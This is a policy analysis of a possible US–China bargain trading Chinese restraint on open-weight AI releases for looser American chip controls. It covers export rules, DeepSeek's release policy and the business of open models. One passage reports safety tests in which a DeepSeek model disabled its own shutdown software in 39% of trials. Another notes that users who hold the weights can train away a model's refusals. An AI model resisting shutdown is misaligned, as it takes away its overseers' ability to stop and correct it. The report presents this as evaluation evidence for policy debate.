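# Chinese Restraint on Open-Weight AI Models in Exchange for American Computing Power

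## The proposed exchange and the background it needs

Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download many of their most capable AI models for free. The United States restricts China's access to the advanced chips that train and run such models. Some commentators have asked whether the two governments could bargain over these policies. China would withhold some future models, delay their release or attach conditions to it (release restraint). In return, the United States would loosen some of its limits on computing power, or compute, by licensing more or better chips for sale to China or by letting Chinese developers rent chips in data centres abroad (a compute concession). Neither government is publicly known to have offered such a deal, and several of the commentators who discuss it reject it.

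### Open weights, closed models and distillation

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer starts with roughly random weights, has the model guess the next fragment of a text, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of fragments, the model can write, program and answer questions. Running the model means using the fixed weights to compute an answer to a user's input. Training a large model occupies a big cluster of chips for weeks or months, whereas running it takes a little compute for every answer, for as long as anyone uses it.

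*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford survey of Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface, so it can watch for misuse and cut off customers. Politicians and journalists mostly call open-weight models "open source", though few developers also publish the training data and code that the term strictly requires.

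Whoever has the file still needs hardware to run the model, and how much depends on the model's size. The smallest models, with about a billion weights, run on a phone. Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file alone takes up about a terabyte of memory, which is too much for a home computer, but anyone who can rent a few servers can run it without much difficulty.

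Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a more capable one, makes the distinction between open and closed models less clear, because even a closed model's outputs can pass on some of its abilities. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, gives an example from physics in the 2026 CFR podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. The leading developer pays physicists to write problems and worked solutions to train its model, and a follower can then collect much the same material by querying that model. DeepSeek has openly distilled its own R1 model, using its outputs to train smaller models built on Alibaba's and Meta's weights.

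Distilling a rival's model is contentious. In summer 2026 American officials accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 from Fable 5, a closed model of the American company Anthropic. Moonshot denied it, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* calls the charge technically weak, since Fable 5 probably came out too late for Kimi K3 to have been trained on its outputs. Distillation substitutes for some of the compute that a developer lacks, as Mallaby's podcast guest Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, points out. He adds that it speeds up only parts of training and does not reduce the cost of running a model.

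### Why nobody can recall a published weight file

Publishing weights means copying a file to a public site, usually Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. The developer can delete the page the next day, but by then copies are on machines it doesn't know about, and the licences that Chinese developers now favour allow the holders to pass them on. Nobody has a list of those holders, so Meinhardt and colleagues use indirect measures, such as download counts and the number of derivative models that people build from an original and upload. In September 2025, 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were built from Chinese models, and the original developers do not control those files either.

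The developer loses its safeguards along with the file. It may have trained the model to refuse, say, requests for help with a cyberattack, but a user who holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. It also loses the off switch. Mallaby's example is a large cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both companies noticed and shut off access. Had the attackers been running a downloaded model, there would have been no account to close. (The companies stepped in only once an attack was under way, so closed access is a remedy here and no guarantee.)

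An exchange could therefore cover only unreleased models, because those that Chinese developers had released by the end of 2026 will stay in circulation whatever Beijing promises. A model released in breach of the agreement could not be recalled either. Washington cannot take back chips once they are in China, but it can stop shipping more and order American cloud companies to end rentals. McGuire points out that ending rentals works much faster, because a halt in chip sales takes years to have much effect.

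### The Chinese developers

More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish capable models, by the count of Meinhardt and colleagues, and four of them dominate the discussion.

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen, which in September 2025 became the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. Its flagship family at the end of that year, Qwen3, is open.
- DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, sells V4 Pro as its higher-end model and in September 2026 brought out the smaller, open-weight V4.1 Flash, as Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) notes.
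- Moonshot AI, a start-up with money from Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models; Kimi K3, the one in the distillation dispute, is open.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and counts state bodies among its funders. It published the weights of its GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 in 2025, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations records further open releases by Z.ai and Moonshot in June 2026.

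Such a list goes out of date within months, which is a reason to doubt any agreement that names particular models. It also omits Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax and others that publish weights, so a promise from only the four listed would leave gaps within China.

In early December 2025, 22 Chinese open releases ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers and vote for the better one. The ranking is weak evidence of dangerous abilities, because the votes measure what people like and, as Meinhardt and colleagues warn, developers can game the rankings. It is consistent with the statement in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, from August 2026, that open models now come mainly from China. If that is right, decisions in Hangzhou and Beijing largely determine how strong a model the rest of the world can download.

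### How chip controls and open releases became linked

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models and the equipment for making them. According to McGuire, every advanced chip needs American technology somewhere in its manufacture, so Washington claims the right to license its export even when a foreign company designs and makes it. The first Trump administration had used this power against one company, Huawei, in 2020, and the Biden administration used it against all of China for certain types of chip. After the rules were tightened in October 2023, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had only the H20 to sell in China, a processor designed to comply with them, according to the Brussels think tank ECIPE. For a long time the controls did not cover rented chips. In early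 2026, McGuire said, DeepSeek could still have legally trained its next model entirely on an American cloud. A new rule of November 2026 narrows this gap.

Chinese developers responded to scarce chips partly by building models that need less compute. Most of their large open models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the model into many sub-networks and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. The amount of computation depends roughly on the number of weights in use, so a very large model can run with as little computation as a much smaller one. Meinhardt and colleagues give the figures for the four developers' main models of 2025, and the last column is calculated from those figures by division.

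| Developer and model | Weights in total | Weights in use per token | Share in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (largest) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9% |

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, brought this approach to world attention, and Nvidia's shares suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history. McGuire thinks the number of chips DeepSeek claimed was far too low, and mentions private guesses that the model's true cost was around $500 million. The chip shortage also persisted despite the gains in efficiency. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, noted at the end of 2025 that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese firms still reported difficulty improving their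 models because they lacked advanced compute.

Scarcity of chips probably helps explain why the models are open, as well as why they are efficient and therefore cheap to run. A company that publishes its weights does not have to supply the chips for everyone who uses them. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own, and their clients run the models on other providers' machines or on their own premises. Chinese policymakers also welcome open-weight AI because it helps blunt the American chip controls, according to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). The two halves of the exchange are therefore already linked from Beijing's point of view, because the United States would be asking China to give up part of its response to the controls, and China could reasonably ask for some relief from them in return.

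A shortage of computing power only partly explains why Chinese developers publish their weights. Alibaba publishes weights even though it has a large cloud business. Baidu, whose chief executive used to praise closed models, switched to open release in June 2025, when the success of free rivals was pushing developers that way. Researchers at these companies also want standing among their peers abroad. More chips alone would therefore not lead Chinese developers to stop publishing, so a bargain would need a commitment about releases.

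### Who has raised the exchange

Mallaby has come closest to advocating the exchange. He supported the chip controls in 2022 but changed his mind after an eight-day visit to China in 2026, during which he estimates he had about 30 conversations on AI. In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, he proposed an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both governments would review models before release, much as the American drug regulator reviews medicines, and neither would allow open weights, which goes well beyond restraint on some releases. If China needed the "sweetener" of looser chip controls, he said, that would be "a trade worth considering". He would not give up the controls unilaterally, and he is not at all certain that a deal is available.

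His case depends on the United States giving away little. He estimates that the controls have left China only about six months behind, and argues that an open-weight model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos would give criminals and terrorists a serious weapon. McGuire agrees that powerful open models are dangerous, but thinks the United States would be giving away more. The compute that a frontier model needs keeps growing, so he expects the controls to hurt China more each year, and a concession that looks small in 2026 could look very large by 2028. He also sees no need to offer chips. If no government wants a model in circulation that helps people make biological weapons, China already has reason enough to hold such a model back.

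MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe almost exactly this trade, stronger chips in exchange for limits on open models, and say Washington should not even contemplate it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects the broader idea of "chips for safety".

Official talks have so far kept AI and chip controls separate. Presidents Trump and Xi did not discuss chip controls when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). The controls were also left out in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent spoke of exchanging practices for testing advanced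 models before their release, in a speech covered by *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest the published agenda has come to release restraint, and it was not tied to any concession. The AI result that Bessent announced after the meeting was an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that this understanding appears in no written statement. These reports cannot rule out that one side has raised an exchange confidentially, because they would not show it.

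Chip access has come up in earlier talks between the two countries. At the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In July 2025, Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip to resume after a three-month ban. Caixin's *U.S., China Ease Rare Earth and Chip Export Controls* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this was part of negotiations over rare earths, metals for which American industry depends on China. The United States has therefore traded compute before, though not in exchange for restraint on models.

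### What a deal would have to settle

Negotiators would need to decide which releases to restrict. A rule could cover every model above some measured level of dangerous ability, or only models with certain skills, such as hacking, and it would have to bind companies that are still unknown. Negotiators would also need to estimate what withholding a release is worth. China would lose some influence and business by holding a model back, but the United States would gain little if a developer in France or California released a comparable open model a few months later.

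The American side of the exchange is no simpler. Chips sold outright and chips rented abroad differ in how quickly Washington can withdraw them, and it is unclear how much China wants the chips on offer. In November 2026, Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Verification is also uneven. A forbidden release by a known company would be public within hours, but it may be hard to tell whether a model that China says it is withholding exists.

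*Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that Beijing is already considering tighter controls on the export of its most advanced models. If those reports are accurate, the United States might give up computing power for restraint it would have got anyway. That computing power would also help Chinese developers train stronger models, which would make any later breach of the agreement more harmful.

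## What China could promise, and how it could bind its developers

Release restraint could mean anything from a round of tests to the end of Chinese open weights. The six versions below run roughly from weakest to strongest. The order depends on the details, since a two-year delay would burden a company more than a capability threshold that none of its models reaches.

### Six possible promises

The mildest promise is to test before release. A developer would measure how much each new model helps with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and give the results to a regulator or the public before uploading the weights. It could then upload them whatever the results were, so the only breach would be an upload without a test report. That would still be a change for some companies. DeepSeek's documentation for V3.2, a model it published in December 2025, mentions no safety tests before release,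 as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out. (DeepSeek may have run some and kept the results to itself.)

A promise to test means little if the developer can choose the tests. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran on a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of the tests. When it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. A company could report either number and truthfully claim to have tested for loss of control. Fangcun also could use only DeepSeek's public interface, and a group with only that access can't test a model until the developer has put it online.

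A developer that promised a delay could still publish its weights, but later. Developers sometimes have a short delay already. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. A promise might extend those eleven days to six months. During that time, customers could use the model only through Moonshot's service, and the owners of vulnerable software would have time to find and repair flaws that the model can exploit. Uploading the weights early would be a breach. The agreement would need to specify when the six months start. The public launch is a better starting point than the end of training, which only the company can observe.

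A developer could remove dangerous abilities by leaving certain material out of the training data, or by training the finished model until it loses a skill. It could then publish only the altered weights and keep the full version on its own servers. Teaching the model to refuse requests would not be enough, since users can undo that. A published model would breach the agreement if it still had the forbidden skill, or regained it after a little further training. The agreement would have to set a limit on that training, such as a fixed amount of computing time for the testers. Without a limit, testers could teach the skill to almost any model, so almost every release would count as a breach.

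Under a capability threshold, developers would test their models as before, but could release the weights only of models that scored below the threshold. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar whose work Cheung and Wang summarise, wants the government to set such a threshold with a negative list. The list would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. A developer would breach the rule by publishing a model above the threshold, or by testing so carelessly that a dangerous model scored below it. A fixed threshold would cover more models every year, but one set at the level of the world's best model would never cover a developer that stayed slightly behind.

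If China promised closed release only, its companies would sell access to their new models without publishing the weights. ByteDance already does this with its Doubao models, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only through its programming interface. The promise would hurt DeepSeek and Z.ai more, because they have no large cloud from which to sell access. Publishing the weights of any new model would be a breach, but negotiators would also have to decide whether to allow private deliveries, in which a bank or ministry abroad receives the weights and runs them on its own machines. The developer has almost as little control over such a copy as over a public one, and it can leak.

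A full ban would cover every new weight file from China, whoever made it and however small the model. This is close to what Mallaby has in mind for both countries. A student in Chengdu who adapts an old Qwen model and uploads the result would violate it, so Beijing would have to police everyone with a Hugging Face account, not just a dozen or so companies. The ban would also block many harmless models. It's hard to see why China would agree to it when a threshold would deal with the dangerous ones.

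### From the July meetings to the October draft

In early July 2026, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that China's Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. Two of the people said officials were still discussing the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether or when the limits would take effect. Cheung and Wang add that officials at the meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

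Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, called the Reuters report "not at all conclusive" in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* He wrote that limits on open models could mean withholding the best ones or training them to be less capable before release. He added that Alibaba and ByteDance already kept their top products closed. Of the three companies, then, only Z.ai was publishing its best work and stood to lose that option.

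Nine days after the Reuters report, Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and that within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 to become the first Chinese model to lead a well-known frontend coding ranking. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Moonshot released the weights later that month.

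The release shows that no general ban was in force in July, but not that Beijing is unable or unwilling to restrain its developers. There is no public sign that the ministry had asked Moonshot to hold anything back, and Moonshot is not among the companies named as taking part in the meetings.

The ministry made its plan public on 16 October, when it and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Officials began work on the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies, according to a state broadcaster's account summarised in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The July meetings were probably part of that consultation. Two Beijing lawyers quoted in the same account said the text had changed since a first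 version some months earlier and now reflected several of the companies' concerns.

### What the export catalogue would do to a weight file

Chinese law divides technologies into three classes for export. Companies may export most technologies after registering the contract, but they need a licence for restricted ones and may not export prohibited ones. Beijing has used its catalogue of restricted and prohibited technologies in a dispute with Washington before. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

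Of the 23 AI entries in the October draft, 6 are in the prohibited class and 17 in the restricted one, by the count in Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. The restricted class would include the core technology of large models, meaning the weights as well as source code, architecture and training methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) (MOFCOM is the Ministry of Commerce) explains that a model would fall under this entry if it met any one of three conditions:

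- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It is among the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

The first condition covers no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight in use for each token of training data. One of Alibaba's largest models is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. By Alibaba's naming convention, that means 2.4 trillion weights, with 95 billion in use per token. By the rule of thumb, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth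 of the threshold.

Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models meet the second condition because they have more than 2 trillion weights. A company could stay below that threshold by building its next model with 1.9 trillion, but models are generally getting larger, and Alibaba said in September that it planned some with 5 to 10 trillion. The third condition is so broad that a model could meet it by being popular, cheap to train or unusually safe. The draft also doesn't name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree.

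Accounts of the draft differ on whether the size and ranking conditions apply only to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times describes them that way. ChinaTalk presents the conditions as enough on their own, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training on important data as a separate ground for control. If The Straits Times is right, the entry covers far fewer models.

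The draft would allow open releases even of models that the entry covers. In published answers to questions, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, so that a company can export almost as soon as it files. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Providing access to a model through an app or programming interface does not count as exporting it, but installing a restricted model abroad does. Such an installation gets an automatic licence only in lower-risk cases, such as on a Chinese company's own overseas cloud.

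A company that wanted to deliver the weights of a restricted model to one foreign bank could face a real licensing decision, whereas a company that released the same weights to the whole world would get its licence automatically. This is odd from a safety point of view, but makes more sense if the aim is to protect Chinese know-how in sales and takeovers. ChinaTalk puts the controls on frontier models among those that seem mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The United States would want open release to face the stricter review.

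The prohibited class is closer to what Washington would want. It includes AI technology for generating malicious code that evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Prohibited technology cannot get a licence of any kind, so automatic licences would not be an option. But it is unclear whether the entry would cover a general-purpose model that is very good at writing malware. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that the classification may depend on whether a system is specially or mainly meant for sensitive uses, and Kimi K3 and its rivals are general-purpose models. If the ministry read the entry broadly, it would have a capability threshold for hacking without writing a new rule.

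There may also be a geographical gap. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to the outside. A Chinese developer that trained a model in a rented data centre in Malaysia and published it from there could argue that the weights had never been in China, though this would be harder to argue for the code and methods its engineers brought with them. The final text may close this gap. Until it does, granting remote access to compute could move training to places where the catalogue gives less control over the resulting models.

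The only part of Announcement 48 that took effect at once was a registration rule. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. Registration informs the ministry but is not a licence. Companies must register when they license Chinese technology for use abroad, among other cases, and the form includes a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Companies seem to have understood it that way, since DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing abroad by 22 October, according to the state broadcaster's account in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

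The consultation ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes to the catalogue as a proposal. Neither the controls nor the automatic licences for open releases are therefore settled. In the meantime, companies have a reason to publish large models quickly, because the final rule will not cover anything already public.

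### Beijing's other means

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public inside the country, such as chatbots, but do not obviously cover model weights posted on an American website. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025) mentions that open-source AI has exemptions in the system under which developers register models before deployment. This is weak evidence because it comes from a short item on a cryptocurrency news site, though the exemption would fit with the automatic licences in the October draft.

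The National Security Law idea from the July meetings concerns leaks and theft. A company that publishes its own weights has neither stolen nor leaked them, unless the state has first declared them secret. The law would be more useful for protecting a promise already in force. If Moonshot agreed to keep a model closed and an employee uploaded the weights anyway, prosecutors could charge the employee under it.

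Informal instruction is the quickest way to restrain developers. An official can tell a company's managers to postpone a release, whether the file would have gone to a server in China or the United States. But the instruction may not be written down, in which case Washington could not point to a rule that China had broken, and Beijing could withdraw the instruction as quietly as it had given it. Informal instruction also works best on companies that officials already know.

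| Means | Position in early December 2026 | Reach over a weight file posted abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim export registration | In force since 16 October | Apparently yes, but it only requires notice |
| Catalogue, restricted class | Draft | Yes, with automatic licences for open releases |
| Catalogue, prohibited class | Draft | Yes, if the model itself counts as a listed technology |
| Generative AI rules | In force | Probably none, as they govern services inside China |
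| National Security Law | Officials raised its use in July | Leaks and theft; doubtful for a voluntary release |
| Informal instruction | Available at any time | Yes, through the company's managers |

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

In early December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its own policy on "systemic risk", the risk that a very capable model causes harm on a large scale. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek places a new model at one of three levels in each area, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

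At level 1, the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model already available, and DeepSeek may publish the weights. At level 2, it equals or beats that model but has not reached the global frontier. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must check the model against its "red lines" (outcomes the company has decided not to allow), reduce the risks and formally approve the release. It must also test the model without the protective filters of its online service and consider a release in stages. At level 3, the model equals or beats the best in the world. DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it can demonstrate, and has documented internally, a sufficient margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red lines.

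Suppose a new model matches the best closed model at hacking but trails existing open models in biology. It would be at level 3 for cyberattacks and level 1 for biology. The weights can't be split by subject, so the cyberattack level would presumably determine how the whole model is treated. This design is more sensible than the ranking condition in the government's draft, under which a model could face controls because many people use it.

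The policy's weakness is that its levels are relative. Level 1 assumes that a model adds little danger if people can already download a stronger one. That is reasonable for a single company, but when several companies reason this way, each stronger release lets the others freely publish more capable models. If Moonshot published a model with better hacking skills, DeepSeek's next model could drop from level 2 to level 1 without being any less dangerous.

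The threshold for level 3 moves too, mostly with the closed American models. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had only 5% of America's compute and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. A developer that far behind will rarely reach level 3. Its model could be capable of helping with a serious cyberattack and still stay at level 2 because an American company has a better one. DeepSeek would have to check such a model against its red lines, but the presumption against publishing applies only at level 3. With more chips from a compute concession, DeepSeek could get closer to the frontier, where that presumption, the strictest part of its policy, would apply more often.

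DeepSeek sets the red lines itself, judges whether the margin is sufficient and can change the policy at any time. But an advantage of basing a government rule on this policy is that a leading Chinese developer has already accepted it. The ministry could, for example, grant automatic licences only to companies that had completed the tests in DeepSeek's policy and filed the results.

Neither of the two reports on the policy mentions a similar one at Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot. Alibaba does withhold some models, but apparently for commercial reasons. Cheung and Wang note that Chinese media described a disagreement there in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release the weights in full and management prioritized revenue from paid access. On 4 December, according to TechNode, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller model than its largest ones. Moonshot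 published its most capable model in full. If only DeepSeek follows a safety rule, users who cannot get its strongest model can use Moonshot's instead.

### Can Beijing deliver restraint?

Webster argued in July that China's government has regulatory power "at the ready" to limit open releases, and that the absence of limits suggests officials are not worried enough to use it. Thorbecke's newspaper column on the October draft, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, likewise concluded that Beijing was making clear that it could stop the flow of open models, though it was not doing so. Citing the New York Times, 聯合新聞網's *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險* reports that a Carnegie Endowment researcher thinks the Chinese leadership would never let truly dangerous models out without restrictions, because it puts security first.

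Some evidence supports this view. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week of the announcement. Beijing also showed its power over AI companies after Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed, as ChinaTalk recounts. But neither case resembles the restraint that the United States would want in exchange for computing power. Registration demanded very little of the two companies, since they went on to publish anyway. The Manus deal had one buyer and one seller, and the authorities could undo it after the signing, whereas they could not undo the release of a weight file. Beijing is not publicly known to have stopped any company from publishing a model it was about to release.

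Others think the Chinese government is undecided. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* contrasts Xi's encouragement of open source in a July speech with the actions of the planning ministry, which tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body, which began drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. But a government can favour open models in general and still want rules for the riskiest ones, and Xi himself warned about the pace of AI in the same speech.

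Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards such a combination, which Chinese scholars call tiered governance. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed. By late July, a commentary account of the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public. The October draft contains parts of this scheme, but it grants licences for open releases automatically, without the security assessment that would make the middle tier a real restraint.

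Some people in the industry doubt that more is needed. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the compute to run them at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States has stronger models anyway. That argument is about threats to China from a rival state. It applies less to a criminal group that needs only a few rented servers, and it doesn't apply to harm to other countries.

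Beijing could therefore probably stop a large, known company from publishing, though this has not been tested, and it is less certain that Beijing would be willing to. The legal change would be small. The ministry could end automatic licences for open releases above an agreed capability threshold and require a security assessment instead. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), an opinion piece on the Hong Kong site HK01, already describes the catalogue as a counterweight to American hardware controls. To use the catalogue to back a promise of restraint, the ministry would have to start refusing licences to companies whose open releases it has so far encouraged.

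## What open releases bring China in revenue, industry and influence

How readily Beijing would refuse those licences depends on what open releases are worth to it. Companies earn nothing from the model files they release, so they make money by selling related services. The state also hopes for benefits beyond this revenue, such as customers for Chinese chips and standing in poorer countries.

### How a company earns from a free model

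Analysts cited in Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* say few customers are likely to run a model the size of Kimi K3 on their own machines because of the computing costs. The others pay a company to run it, usually at a price per million tokens. If they pay the developer, the free weights have served as advertising for its paid service.

Z.ai's accounts show this best, because its Hong Kong listing requires it to publish them. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was 954 million yuan, of which 825 million came from its developer platform and programming interface, according to 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. That share was 86.5%, up from 15.2% a year earlier. Revenue from installing its general models on clients' own premises fell from 148 million yuan to 67 million. The hosted business now makes a gross profit,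 partly because Z.ai has roughly doubled its average price since the start of the year. The company still lost 2.07 billion yuan overall because it spent more than twice its revenue on research and development.

An open release also lets any cloud company run the model on its own servers and undercut the developer. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 therefore requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. In August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting K3, which it would receive without supplying any chips. The talks were at an early stage, and Reuters reported that the auditing of token use was one of several open questions. Moonshot already has similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms.

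A company short of chips benefits especially when others host its models. After K3's launch, Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers so it could keep serving existing ones, according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026). If Amazon ran the model, Moonshot could earn some revenue from customers it had to turn away.

Open weights also help Chinese companies overcome customers' distrust. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that the company kept its flagship closed in 2024 and switched to open weights after DeepSeek's success with R1. Without open weights, he said, Z.ai would not get into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API", meaning access through the company's own programming interface. A customer who uses the same model in an American data centre doesn't have to send its data to a Chinese company.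 Z.ai told Global Times (2026) that Amazon made GLM-5.3 generally available on its Bedrock cloud service in October.

Alibaba gives Qwen away to attract customers to Alibaba Cloud. A firm that starts with a free model may soon need servers to run it and help connecting it to other software, and Alibaba sells both. Alibaba's marketing material names HP and AstraZeneca as clients, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

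Open release also brings benefits that are harder to count. Outside developers find faults in a published model and adapt it to new languages at their own expense, although the permissive licences that Chinese companies now favour don't require these developers to share their work. Publishing models also raises researchers' standing, which probably helps start-ups hire people who could earn more elsewhere.

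For now, investors may be a larger source of money than customers. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion by October 2026, according to 晚点LatePost and Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion from a share sale in July, roughly 28 times its revenue for the previous six months. It is unclear how much of this is due to openness, because investors also fund good closed models. Anthropic keeps its leading models closed, and its revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

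### What the adoption and revenue figures measure

Commentators most often cite downloads, which are the weakest evidence of use. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* puts the share for Chinese models at 41% over a more recent year. The two counts may use different methods, so the true rise could be smaller. Downloads also only count copies of a file. One company's servers may download the same model hundreds of times, and a student may download it once and never open it.

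Derivative models are better evidence because each one took some work to make. Cheung and Wang, using a figure from March 2026, put the number built on Qwen at more than 100,000, and Just Security puts it at more than 200,000. But the work can be slight, as many uploads to Hugging Face are compressed copies made to fit a model onto a smaller machine.

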